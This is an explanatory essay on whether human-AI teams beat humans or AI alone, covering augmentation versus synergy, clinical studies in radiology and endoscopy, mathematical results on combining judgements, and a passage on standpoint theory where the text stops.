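# Do Diverse Human Perspectives Improve AI Decisions? The Arguments and the Evidence on Human-AI Teams

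## What is being compared, and where humans take part

In a human-AI team, a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both contribute to one decision. For example, a radiologist might use image-analysis software, or a judge might consult a computed risk score. People also contribute earlier, when they design such systems, label the examples from which the systems learn, and rate the results. A common argument holds that both kinds of contribution improve AI decisions, because people notice things that machines miss and because people with different lives notice different things. Testing that argument requires a comparison, and the result depends largely on which comparison is made.

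Before removing a brain tumour, surgeons often want an MRI image taken after an injection of gadolinium, a contrast agent that makes some tumours light up, or "enhance". Some patients cannot have the injection because of an allergy or poor kidney function, so it would help to know from the ordinary scan whether contrast would reveal anything. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven consultant radiologists and an AI model on this task. Both worked only from the images taken before the injection, and the image taken after it supplied the right answer. Each radiologist read 100 cases, with and without the model's prediction. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to scans with and without enhancing tumour, was 69.8% for the radiologists alone, 74.3% for the radiologists with the model, and 82.4% for the model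 alone.

The team beat the radiologists by four and a half points but fell eight points short of the model, so "the team did better" is meaningless without specifying which of the two it is being compared with.

The researchers also tried the reverse, feeding each radiologist's answer and confidence into the model. This scored 84.1%, higher than the radiologists and 1.7 points higher than the model alone. Each of the model's figures is uncertain by about five points either way, so the gain over the model alone is suggestive at most. Still, the same doctors and software made quite different teams depending on which of them produced the final answer.

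### Augmentation, synergy and the missing figure

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish these claims with two terms. *Augmentation* means that the team does better than the human alone. *Synergy* means that the team does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. The radiologists with the model's help achieved augmentation but not synergy, since they scored 74.3, against 69.8 for radiologists alone and 82.4 for the model alone. Many papers call synergy "complementarity". One of them, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), pointed out that in earlier studies where the AI's explanations improved the team's performance, the AI alone had done better than the team.

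A team with a competent human in it can score lower than the AI alone. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) sort every yes-or-no case by whether the person's own judgement, the AI output and the final decision were right or wrong. The team's score can differ from the AI's only in cases where the person overrules the AI, so the team scores higher only if overruling corrects more errors than it introduces.

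Suppose the software reads 82 of 100 scans correctly, and a doctor makes the final decision on each one. The doctor corrects 6 of the software's 18 mistakes but wrongly overrules 14 of its correct answers, so the team gets 74 right. (These numbers are invented to match the scores above.) Accepting the other 12 mistakes is *over-reliance*, and rejecting the 14 correct answers is *under-reliance*. Anyone who looks only at the six corrections will conclude that the human safeguard works, even though the team did worse than the software alone.

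This calculation is often impossible because the AI-alone score is missing. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a self-updating survey of experiments with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), covers 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers. Only 171 of these effects include a score for the AI alone. The rest can be used to test for augmentation but not for synergy.

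Radiology has the same gap, partly because of what regulators require. US regulations require makers of medical image analysers to show that the device improves the performance of the person reading the images, according to *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration. This is a test of augmentation, so a device could pass even if the software alone read better than the doctor using it. In breast screening, the review *Artificial intelligence in mammography* counted 18 studies that assessed the software as an independent reader, 8 that compared radiologists with and without it, and only 5 that made both comparisons, which are needed to judge synergy.

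According to the 2024 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments), augmentation is a good yardstick where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If a doctor must sign the report anyway, the useful question is whether the tool helps the doctor. But Steyvers and Kumar (2023) argue in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that when the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can improve simply by copying it every time. Legal and ethical reasons aside, they find it unclear why a person should then take part at all. Both points seem right, but they answer different questions. The argument that human perspectives improve AI decisions is about what people add to the machine, so the baseline that matters for it is the AI alone.

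A comparison should also specify which humans it involves. *AI-assisted radiologists vs. standard double reading for rib fracture detection* compared junior doctors working with AI to the standard pairing of a junior and a senior doctor. That is a harder test than a comparison with one unaided reader. In *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2022) criticise an easier test, which compares machine learning (ML) models with untrained online workers on tasks that call for an expert. There is no reason to expect such workers to have knowledge that the model lacks.

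Synergy by itself also doesn't mean that a team is good. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) observe in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that two poor judges can achieve synergy by doing slightly better together than either does alone, even if they still perform poorly. Synergy is impossible with a flawless AI system because there is nothing left to improve, but a person who always defers to that system will be right every time.

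### Building a system and sharing its decisions

The radiologists in the brain-scan study were *in the loop*, meaning they took part in the decision on each case. *Participation in development* happens earlier and affects every decision the system later makes, including those no person looks at.

People first take part at the design stage, when engineers, managers and clients decide what the system will predict, what information it will use, and what will count as success. The system then needs *training data*, the examples a program uses to adjust its internal numbers until its outputs fit. The examples often need labels, which annotators supply, for instance by marking that a scan shows a tumour or that a comment is an insult.

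Developers first train a *language model*, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, most of which people wrote for other purposes. The trained model can continue almost any text fluently, but not always in a way that anybody wants, so developers add *human feedback*. Raters compare several answers to the same question and mark the best one, and further training makes similar answers more likely. The raters' preferences therefore shape the answers that everyone else receives.

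Some developers also consult members of the public, or people the system will affect, about the rules it should follow. Before release, testers look for failures, and will mostly find the kinds they think to look for. Once the system is used for individual decisions, a person may make the final decision or may give the software an opinion, as the radiologists did in the reversed arrangement. *Human-AI Symbiosis* (2021), a survey of such teams, notes that a system needs some way to determine when human input is worth having if the person is there to make up for its weaknesses. When the AI is there to make up for the person's weaknesses, the person has to understand its output well enough to recognise when it is helpful.

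Measuring what people contribute during development requires a separate baseline. The "AI alone" in a study already reflects the work of its designers, annotators and testers, so the comparison counts their contribution as part of the AI's performance. A finding that doctors add nothing to a model's accuracy would therefore leave open whether the people who built the model added a great deal. Answering that question requires comparing two systems that are alike except for the people who made them. Rastogi and colleagues describe a related asymmetry between humans and AI. Training data may contain narrow slices of decisions by a vast number of people, whereas a person learns mostly from their own cases and those of a few colleagues.

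### Questions with and without a correct answer

The question of whether a tumour will enhance has a *ground truth*, a correct answer against which to score judgements, which the contrast scan provides. But Ferrario and colleagues stress that synergy can be measured only once the correct answers are known, so a doctor cannot tell from a good record on last year's patients whom to trust about the current one.

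A developer can also ask five annotators whether a remark is offensive, treat the majority's answer as correct, and compute an accuracy score, but that score measures agreement with the majority. If the remark targets a group to which one annotator belongs, and she alone finds it offensive, her answer counts as wrong. If the developer recruits more people like her, the majority may change, and a system that scored well would then score badly without having changed. A new annotator may therefore change which answer counts as correct, whereas a new person judging the tumour helps to find an answer that is already fixed.

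"Better" must then mean something other than "more accurate". It might mean that the decision reflects the views of the people it affects, that those people were heard, or that someone is accountable for the outcome. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, argue that people must keep authority over value judgements in consequential decisions because an AI system cannot bear responsibility for harm. Experiments on accuracy will not settle whether they are right.

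Many real decisions mix fact and value in ways that are easy to overlook. Rastogi and colleagues recall a hospital tool that used the cost of a patient's care to represent how much care the patient needed. Researchers can check predictions of cost against records, but the choice to let cost represent need was a judgement, and it contributed to worse decisions about care for Black patients than for white ones. A similar problem can arise in lending. Bankers may care about keeping a relationship with a client as well as about the risk of default, and a researcher who scores them only on default will count their loyalty to a client as error.

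### Who differs from whom

"Diversity" can refer to differences between people and machines, among people, or among AI models. Arguments often switch between these meanings. Evidence that a mixed group of people outperforms a uniform group does not show that either group would improve on a machine.

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) combined answers from three kinds of pairs: a person and an image-classifying program, two people, and two different programs. It defines complementarity as the mixed pair beating both other kinds of pair, which is a stricter standard than beating one person and one program. The stricter standard is useful because two judges of any sort often do better than one. When a doctor and a model together beat the model alone, a second model might have done just as well as the doctor and cost less. Only a comparison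 with a pair of models can show whether the doctor added more than a second model would have.

### The claim under test

With these distinctions in place, the argument that human perspectives improve AI decisions comes down to a chain of four claims:

1. People differ from AI systems in what they notice.
2. The difference concerns things that matter to the decision.
3. People and AI systems go wrong on different cases.
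4. Some process exists that turns the difference into better decisions.

Any step in this chain can fail. A doctor can see a patient in person and a judge can talk to a defendant, which Rastogi and colleagues give as examples of information that is hard to supply to a model. But what the doctor sees may have nothing to do with whether a tumour enhances. Even relevant information may not help if the doctor and the software make mistakes on the same faint lesions (researchers measure this overlap as error correlation). And a doctor who would have been right exactly where the software was wrong can still make the result worse by overruling the software when it is right, as in the sum above.

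Steyvers and Kumar distinguish two reasons a human-AI team may fail to achieve synergy. There may have been no usable difference between the person and the AI, in which case even perfect decisions about whom to trust would not have produced synergy, or the difference may have existed but the person failed to use it. To find out which, they propose comparing teams in which the person makes the final decision against a statistical combination of the person's and the AI's independent answers. If the statistical combination outperforms both the person and the AI alone but the person-led team does not, the team's decision process is at fault.

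The third claim needs rewording for value questions, because they have no correct answer and so nobody can "go wrong" in the sense the claim requires. People still judge these questions differently, and someone has to decide whose judgement should count.

No single kind of evidence tests every claim in the chain equally well. Mathematical results show how much a group gains when its members err on different cases, given a rule for combining their answers, but experiments are needed to show whether people and AI systems do err on different cases. Arguments from lived and embodied experience concern what people notice and whether it matters. Studies of builders, annotators and raters examine whether differences between people affect the finished system. Experiments in which people receive AI advice test all four claims at once, so their average result, augmentation without synergy, does not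 by itself show which claim failed. Experiments that combine independent answers by a fixed rule remove the person's choice of whom to trust, so they show more clearly whether the errors differ. Trials with doctors and studies of AI in daily use include what laboratory tasks often leave out, such as expertise, time pressure and information that only the human has.

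## Mathematical results on diversity and combined judgement

If a person and an AI system make mistakes on different cases, one can sometimes make up for the other's mistakes. Mathematicians have studied this effect since the eighteenth century, first in juries and lately in human-AI teams. Their results are exact, but some compare a group with its average member and others with its worst. Those comparisons can't establish synergy, which requires the group to outperform its best member.

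### Averaging numerical guesses

Take a question whose answer is a number, such as how many patients a clinic will see tomorrow. Call the truth t, the guesses x₁ to xₙ, and their average m. The error of each guess splits into its distance from the average and the average's distance from the truth:

xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − m) + (m − t)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (xᵢ − m)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − t) + (m − t)². Now average this over all the guesses. The middle term vanishes, because distances from an average always sum to zero, and rearranging the rest gives

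(m − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance (how widely they spread). This is the *diversity prediction theorem*. It holds for any set of numbers, whoever or whatever produced them.

Suppose the truth is 50 and the guesses are 40 and 64. Their average, 52, is closer to the truth than either guess. The squared errors of the guesses are 100 and 196, which average 148. Each guess is 12 away from 52, so the variance is 144. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error leaves 4, which is the squared error of the average guess.

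Suppose the truth is again 50, but an AI system guesses 52 and a human guesses 80. Their average is 66, which is off by 16, while the AI's guess alone is off by 2. The theorem still holds (452 − 196 = 256, the square of 16). These two guesses are more diverse than 40 and 64, but their average is much less accurate.

Because variance is never negative, the theorem guarantees only that the average of a group does at least as well as its members do on average. Increasing the variance can also increase the average error, so more variance does not always make the group more accurate. The guess of 80, for example, increased the average error by more than it increased the variance.

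The direction of the human's error matters as much as its size. If the true value is 50 and the AI guesses 52, a plain average improves on the AI's guess only if the human's guess falls between 44 and 52. The human's guess can therefore be up to three times as far from the truth as the AI's, but only if it errs in the opposite direction.

A weighted average can beat the better judge in more cases than a plain average can. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) gives a formula for the best weight on each of two judges and presents it as a correction to the AI's guess. The human helps if moving from the AI's guess towards the human's removes some of the AI's error. Suppose that over many cases the AI typically misses by 2 and the human by 6, neither tends to guess high or low, and their errors are unrelated. Plain averaging gives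 a mean squared error of 10, against 4 for the AI alone. Putting one tenth of the weight on the human and the rest on the AI gives 3.6, slightly better than the AI alone.

If the errors are related, the gain shrinks. *Error correlation* measures this on a scale where 0 means the two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. In this example, the human's judgement should get positive weight only if the correlation is below one third, which is the ratio of the AI's typical error to the human's. For a less accurate human, the correlation would have to be even lower.

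### Votes and shared mistakes

The classic result for yes-or-no questions is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) states that if each juror votes independently and is right with a probability above one half, the majority is more accurate than any single juror. Three jurors who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time, and eleven do so 92% of the time. The effect reverses when the probability is below one half, so three jurors who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time.

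This improvement depends mostly on the jurors' independence. Suppose that the jurors all follow the same source, which is right 70% of the time, on half of all cases and judge independently on the other half. Eleven jurors together are then right 81% of the time instead of 92%, and no jury, however large, can exceed 85%, because adding jurors corrects only the mistakes they make separately.

The pattern of overlap between jurors' errors can matter more than the amount. If three jurors each get 70 of 100 cases right and no two err on the same case, the majority is right on all 100. If exactly two jurors share every mistake, the majority is wrong on 45 cases and right on 55, which is fewer than any juror gets right alone.

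A human and an AI system make a jury of two, which has no majority when they disagree. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) points out that if the pair settles disagreements by tossing a coin, its accuracy is exactly the average of its members' accuracies, whatever their error correlation, so it can't beat the better judge. To do that, the pair needs some information about who is right in a given case, such as how confident each one is, or a third judge to break the tie.

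### "Diversity trumps ability"

A better-known theorem concerns searching for a solution. Hong and Page (2004) showed, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, that a team picked at random from a diverse population can beat a team of the best individual performers. They summed this up as "diversity trumps ability", a slogan that people now apply well beyond what the theorem proves.

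In their model a problem has a finite list of possible solutions, each with a value, and one of them is best. Every solver has a fixed method of moving from one solution to another. When one solver gets stuck, the next takes over from that point, and the team stops only where nobody can improve. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- No solver ever moves to a worse solution.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
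- For every solution short of the best, somebody in the population can move on from it.
- One type of solver has a better average result than every other type.

The teams must also be large enough, and the organisers must pick the "best" team from a very large pool.

A small example shows how a mixed team can outperform a team of better solvers. Suppose a problem has four possible solutions, with values 60, 80, 90 and 100. The better solver moves from 60 or 80 to 90 and gets stuck there. The weaker solver moves from 60 to 80 and gets stuck there, but can move from 90 to 100. Starting from 60, a team of only better solvers ends at 90, whatever its size, while a team with one solver of each kind reaches 100.

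The proof works the same way. A large enough pool contains many copies of the best type of solver, and they fill all the top places. The "team of the best" therefore consists of identical solvers who all get stuck at the same solutions. A large random team includes someone who can improve on each solution where others get stuck.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson called these arguments "fundamentally flawed" and presented them as a misuse of mathematics in the social sciences. The assumptions do contain much of the conclusion. Under the third, a diverse enough team can always make progress, and the losing team has no diversity at all, so the theorem doesn't compare a random team with a team of able people who think differently from one another. The logic also has a gap, because if two imperfect solutions are equally good, one solver might move from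 the first to the second and another might move back, so that the team circles forever. Closing the gap requires a further assumption, such as that no two solutions have the same value.

A defender can accept all this and reply that the theorem was only meant to prove that individual scores are not always enough to pick the best team. The small example does prove that, but it can't show how often real teams are in that position. The computer simulations that accompany the theorem are not much help with this either. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated and analysed two versions of the model and judged both inadequate for studying the trade-off between diversity and ability. They say diversity may sometimes beat ability, but the models give no reliable evidence of when.

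A University of Michigan press release from the time, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, explains that "diversity" in the theorem means differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it, not necessarily differences of race, gender, age or life experience. The model leaves open the factual question of whether those social and personal differences lead people to approach problems differently.

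The point about copies still applies to human-AI groups. Ten runs of the same AI model resemble a team of clones, and a weaker solver with a different method might get past the point where all ten stop. That solver could equally be a person or a different AI model. The team must also be able to recognise an improvement, because the first assumption rules out moves to worse solutions. This is realistic for a computer program that either passes or fails its tests, but not for a doctor who disagrees with software about a scan, since neither can check the answer on the spot. On questions of value, people may not even agree about which solutions are improvements.

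### One hundred yes-or-no cases

Most human-AI experiments involve such uncheckable judgements, often with only two possible answers. Suppose a human and an AI system separately judge the same 100 cases, with these invented results:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 65 | 10 | 75 |
| Human wrong | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The AI alone scores 85 out of 100 and the human alone scores 75. Both are wrong on 5 cases, so a team that chooses between their answers can score at most 95. Because the human and the AI make different mistakes, the team can gain up to ten points over the AI alone. To gain all ten, it would have to choose correctly every time the two disagree.

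Ferrario proves that this ceiling applies to any procedure, with any number of people and AI systems, that ends by picking one member's answer in each case. Averaging numerical estimates can beat the ceiling, as the average of 40 and 64 did by beating both. Averaging probabilities cannot do this for a yes-or-no question. If a tumour is present and two judges put its probability at 60% and 80%, any figure between those is worse than 80%. To do better, the team needs a probability higher than both, which is sometimes justified. For example, if two judges start from even odds, draw on independent evidence and each arrive at 70%, their combined evidence supports a probability of about 84%. Ferrario uses the case-by-case ceiling as the standard to beat, which is much harder than achieving synergy. In the table, it would take a score of 96, compared with 86 for synergy.

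The ceiling depends on how much the two judges' mistakes overlap. If the scores stay at 85 and 75 but the human is wrong on all 15 cases that the AI gets wrong, the ceiling drops to 85, because the human can't correct any of the AI's mistakes. If the two never get the same case wrong, the ceiling is 100. The error correlation is 0.73 in the first situation and −0.24 in the second. In the table it is 0.08, so the two judges' errors are close to independent.

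A human with the last word helps only if they correct more of the AI's wrong answers than they replace correct ones with wrong ones. In this example, the human could correct 10 wrong answers but could also overturn 20 correct ones. Overruling the AI on 7 of the 10 and 8 of the 20 shows some discernment but still lowers the score to 84. When the two disagree, the AI is right two times in three, so the human's 75% accuracy is not enough reason to overrule it. The human should do so only on evidence that is more than twice as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

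### How much weaker the human can be

Steyvers and colleagues, who compared mixed pairs with pairs of people and pairs of programs, worked out how accuracy and correlation trade off against each other. In their model each judge gives every possible label a score, and the right label stands out from the others by some amount relative to the judge's noise. Call that amount the judge's signal strength, h for the human and m for the machine, and let ρ be the correlation between their scores. The best possible combination then has a signal strength r given by

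r² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)

For two equally good judges this becomes 2h² / (1 + ρ), which is smaller the more they resemble each other.

The researchers then had 145 people and five image-recognition programs sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and bicycle. In their main results, the scores of a person and a program correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two programs. People and programs therefore tended to find different pictures hard. But a person paired with a program outperformed both two people and two programs only when the person and the program were about equally accurate.

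The researchers drew this narrow band using correlations of 0.33 between person and program, 0.62 between people and 0.71 between programs. By the formula, a human who is weaker than the machine then needs about 72% of its signal strength to be a better partner than a second program. If human and machine scores were completely uncorrelated, the human would still need about 41%. The programs are from an earlier generation of image recognition, so the correlations may not carry over to current systems, but the trade-off does not depend on these particular values.

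It is easier for a team to outperform the machine alone, at least in theory. In the same formula, r² exceeds m² by (h − ρm)² / (1 − ρ²), which is never negative. Someone who knew both signal strengths and the correlation could not lose accuracy by considering a second opinion, because they could ignore it if it didn't help. Real teams do sometimes perform worse than the machine alone, so this must be partly because they don't know these quantities or don't use them.

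Guo and colleagues propose a formula for the error correlation above which no team can beat its better member, but the formula is unreliable. For two judges who are each 80% accurate, it gives a cut-off of 3.2, and no correlation can exceed 1. They restrict the formula to judges only slightly better than chance, yet they also quote a cut-off of 0.8 for judges who are 80% accurate.

### Leaning on each judge in the right cases

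Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, approach the problem by dividing cases into kinds, each with its own average error for the human and for the algorithm. In their example, doctors grade a disease from 0 to 5 and miss by 0.75 of a grade on average, while an algorithm misses by 0.5. Two kinds of patient record are equally common:

| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Weight on doctor | Doctor using algorithm |
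|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Second kind | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The team achieves synergy, with an error of 0.45 against the algorithm's 0.50, because the doctor relies more on the algorithm where it is stronger. In a companion example the averages for doctor and algorithm are the same, but the doctor puts a weight of 0.9 on their own judgement for exactly the records where the algorithm is better. The team's error is then 0.79, worse than either alone.

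If the weight is the same for every kind of case, synergy is impossible in this model, since any fixed blend of 0.75 and 0.50 lies between them. It is also impossible if one judge is at least as good as the other on every kind. Synergy is still possible when both judges find the same cases hard, as long as one struggles much more than the other.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a fixed weight of one tenth on the human improved the AI's estimates, because Donahue and colleagues blend the *sizes* of errors. They assume that on each kind of case the team's error lies between the doctor's and the algorithm's. When a team averages the guesses themselves, an overestimate can cancel an underestimate, so the average can be more accurate than either guess. The impossibility result therefore applies to a doctor who leans towards one side or the other, but not to a statistician who averages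 independent estimates.

Under the same assumption, Donahue and colleagues prove that synergy always increases the error for at least one kind of case. For the second kind of record, for example, the error rises from the doctor's 0.35 to 0.46 when the algorithm is added. If the team improved on the doctor for every kind, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor for every kind, and then synergy would be impossible. If the kinds correspond to groups of patients, the average improves while one group gets worse care than before.

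### Why confidence is not enough

In practice nobody hands the doctor a list of the cases on which the algorithm is weak. An obvious substitute is to go with whoever is more confident. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) names two conditions for a team to beat its members: each judge's confidence must track accuracy, and the judges must make different mistakes. Both conditions can hold and the team can still fail, as another invented set of 100 scans shows. The doctor and the software each give a probability that a tumour is present:

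| Number of scans | Tumour present? | Doctor's probability | Software's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Yes | 60% | 20% |
| 15 | Yes | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | No | 60% | 60% |
| 60 | No | 20% | 20% |

Both judges are *calibrated*, meaning that their probabilities match how often tumours occur. The doctor gives 25 scans a 60% chance of showing a tumour, and 15 of them do. She gives 75 scans a 20% chance, and 15 of those do. The same is true of the software. If each judge works alone and answers "yes" above 50% and "no" below it, each gets 75 scans right.

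If the more confident judge decides, the team answers "no" whenever the two disagree, because a probability of 20% is a firmer "no" than 60% is a "yes". All 30 of those scans show tumours, so the team gets them wrong and only 60 scans right overall. Averaging the two probabilities gives 40% on the same scans, which is also a "no", so it produces the same errors.

Peng and colleagues study fixed rules that turn calibrated probabilities from two or more judges into a yes-or-no answer. They prove that any such rule does worse than the least accurate judge on some set of cases, unless it essentially always follows the same judge. They call this a "no free lunch" theorem because calibration alone doesn't guarantee that combining judgements improves accuracy. The theorem covers the worst case, not how often it occurs, so it doesn't show that averaging or majority voting usually fails.

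The result has one exception: if a calibrated judge is certain, giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1, the team can safely follow that judge. The team can't safely do the same at 95%, because the judge may be right much less often in cases where the other judge disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one side the decision and letting the other step in only to correct obvious errors. This would suit a doctor who sees that the software has analysed the wrong patient's scan, but it would be little use for faint lesions about which nobody is certain.

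The other solution is to learn from past cases how the two judges behave together. Someone with records of the scans above would see that the judges disagreed on every scan with a tumour and on no others. A rule based on that pattern would get all 100 right without changing either judge. Real patterns are never so clean, but a doctor who sees only a single probability on a screen lacks this kind of information.

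### Counting the same evidence twice

People who receive AI advice may also misjudge how much of it is new to them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of advice into the value of what the AI adds to the human's own knowledge and a penalty for using the advice badly. Advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the value.

The first part can be large even when both judges are weak. Suppose a disease has odds of 1 to 100, and a doctor will treat only if it is more likely than not. Her examination multiplies the odds by 20, to 1 to 5. The AI, working from separate laboratory data, also arrives at 1 to 5. Neither result alone would change her decision, but together they give odds of 4 to 1, so she treats.

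Suppose instead that the doctor and the AI both rely on the same blood test. The odds of disease start at 1 to 4, and the test triples them to 3 to 4, a probability still below one half. The AI, having used only that test, also reports that the findings triple the odds. If the doctor treats this report as new evidence, she triples the odds again to 9 to 4 and treats the patient. The AI's advice was accurate and her own judgement had been sound, but she made the wrong decision because she counted the same test twice. Amin and colleagues call this mistake *correlation neglect*, and they cite experiments in which people make it when they combine information from several sources.

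Whether the human, the AI or the human advised by the AI decides best depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the human already has. With little overlap, the advised human does best until the AI becomes good enough to do better alone. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the human's decisions worse, a better AI helps the human outperform both the unaided human and the AI alone, and an even better AI should decide alone. With heavy overlap, the advised human is never the best choice, so the human should decide alone until the AI becomes the better of the two, and the AI should decide alone from then on.

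In all three situations, the AI alone eventually performs best if AI systems keep improving and people do not get better at using them. This result comes from a model in which people always neglect the overlap, so it doesn't predict what trained doctors will do. But it does show that to stay useful as AI improves, a human needs information that the AI lacks and some idea of which information that is.

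### Mutual correction in seven clinical datasets

The formal results so far make assumptions about confidence, weights or information. Campagner and colleagues drop most of these assumptions and consider only who was right before and after the advice. In their terms, *human correction* holds when final decisions that side with the human against the AI are right more often than wrong. Psychologists call the classic example of such a justified exception the "broken leg" case. *Algorithmic correction* is the same condition for decisions that side with the AI against the human. If the team never changes an answer on which human and AI agree, synergy occurs exactly when both conditions hold. If the AI is also more accurate than the human at the start, synergy occurs exactly when human correction holds, which is the same rule as the earlier one about rescues and spoiled answers.

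They then applied this to data from seven medical studies. In each study, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's output, and then made a final decision. In the table below, a rescue is a case where the clinician kept a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong. A spoiled answer is a case where the clinician kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right.

| Study | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI | Rescues | Spoiled answers |
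|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

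AI advice made clinicians more accurate in all seven studies, but only the last three showed synergy. In those three, unaided clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI, and clinicians who saw its advice corrected more of its wrong answers than they rejected right ones. In the first four, the AI was more accurate than unaided clinicians, who rejected its right answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones when they saw its advice.

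Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the four studies without synergy a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI can inhibit synergy if people fail to pick out its errors. They suggest that people who come to rely on a strong AI intervene less. Their own counts suggest instead that clinicians held too firmly to their first answers. In these four studies, clinicians who were right at first kept their answer despite wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time, which does not look much like deference. Clinicians who were wrong at first kept their answer despite correct advice 59% to 84% of the time, compared with only 19% and 23% in the X-ray and colorectal studies.

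The immediate problem was stubbornness, which did more harm because the AI was strong. A more accurate AI leaves people fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to override, so stubbornness can do more harm even if people's habits don't change. Testing whether a strong AI also makes people less watchful would require giving the same clinicians AI systems of different strengths.

In the X-ray study, the team broke the rule about leaving shared answers alone but still beat the AI by ten percentage points. Its clinicians abandoned 16 correct answers they shared with the AI and corrected 10 shared mistakes, a net loss of 6, but their rescues outnumbered the answers they spoiled by 36. This result rests on only 288 judgements. The AI was also simulated in five of the seven studies, including all four that failed. A simulated AI's mistakes reflect how its designers built it, so these counts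 are weak evidence of whether clinicians and real systems err on the same cases.

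## Arguments from lived and embodied experience

Philosophers and psychologists have given three reasons to expect people and AI systems to make mistakes on different cases: people's positions in society affect what they notice, people learn through their bodies, and a person who is present may know a fact that nobody gave the AI system.

All three can apply to the same decision. Suppose a navigation program proposes a route to a wheelchair user. She may know that the station lift broke this morning. She may feel, after years of pushing, that the sideways slope of one pavement will pull her chair towards the road. She may also reject the program's goal, because its designers minimised travel time and she cares more about never getting stranded. A live feed could report the broken lift and a detailed survey might capture the slope, but no sensor would have led the designers to ask how bad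 it is to be stranded.

### What people notice from different social positions

Feminist philosophers and sociologists began to develop *standpoint theory* in the 1970s, adapting Marx's idea that workers' lives reveal things about a class society that owners miss. They start from situated knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* defines as knowledge that reflects the knower's particular perspective. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, argues roughly as follows:

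1. What people do every day shapes and limits what they can understand about society.
2. In an unequal society, people at the top and people at the bottom do different things, so some facts about how the society works are hard to see from the top.
3. Most researchers belong to dominant groups, and their methods do not catch assumptions that they all share.
4. Research that starts from the lives of people at the bottom will therefore raise critical questions that would otherwise go unasked.

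The third premise depends on how scientists check each other's work. If one laboratory has a bias that others don't share, a second laboratory that repeats its experiment will probably get a different result. But if the whole profession shares the bias, the laboratories' errors are again correlated, so both will get the same result and take it as confirmation.

Harding takes an example of an unasked question from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women did most of the work of caring for children, the old and the sick, and of cleaning everyone's homes. This freed some men to manage and theorise, and from their position, caring looked like a natural activity rather than work. They were therefore unlikely to ask why women did it or how the arrangement affected the economy.

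Harding claims that the lives of marginalised people supply the questions, not that marginalised people have the right answers. The answers may lie elsewhere, for instance in the decisions of officials. She also says that anyone can start from such lives. Hegel, for example, was not a slave, but he argued that the relationship between master and slave made more sense from the slave's side.

Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, distinguishes a social location, which people have whether or not they want it, from a standpoint, which they achieve by thinking critically about how their location affects what they know. She rejects the idea that oppressed people automatically know better, and doubts that any advocate of standpoint theory ever held it.

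The best-known example of an achieved standpoint comes from domestic service. In *Learning from the Outsider Within*, Collins (1986) reports that almost 60% of employed Black women in the United States were domestic workers in 1940. They saw white families' private lives up close but never belonged to those families. The sociologist Judith Rollins, who did domestic work for six months as research, once sat in a kitchen writing field notes for ten minutes while her employers talked as if she were not there. Servants could therefore collect evidence that their employers' friends never saw. Wylie adds that servants needed to read their employers' motives well and had no stake in their employers' worldview. But Collins says that Black women's shared standpoint may not be clear to the women themselves, and that Black women scholars should clarify it.

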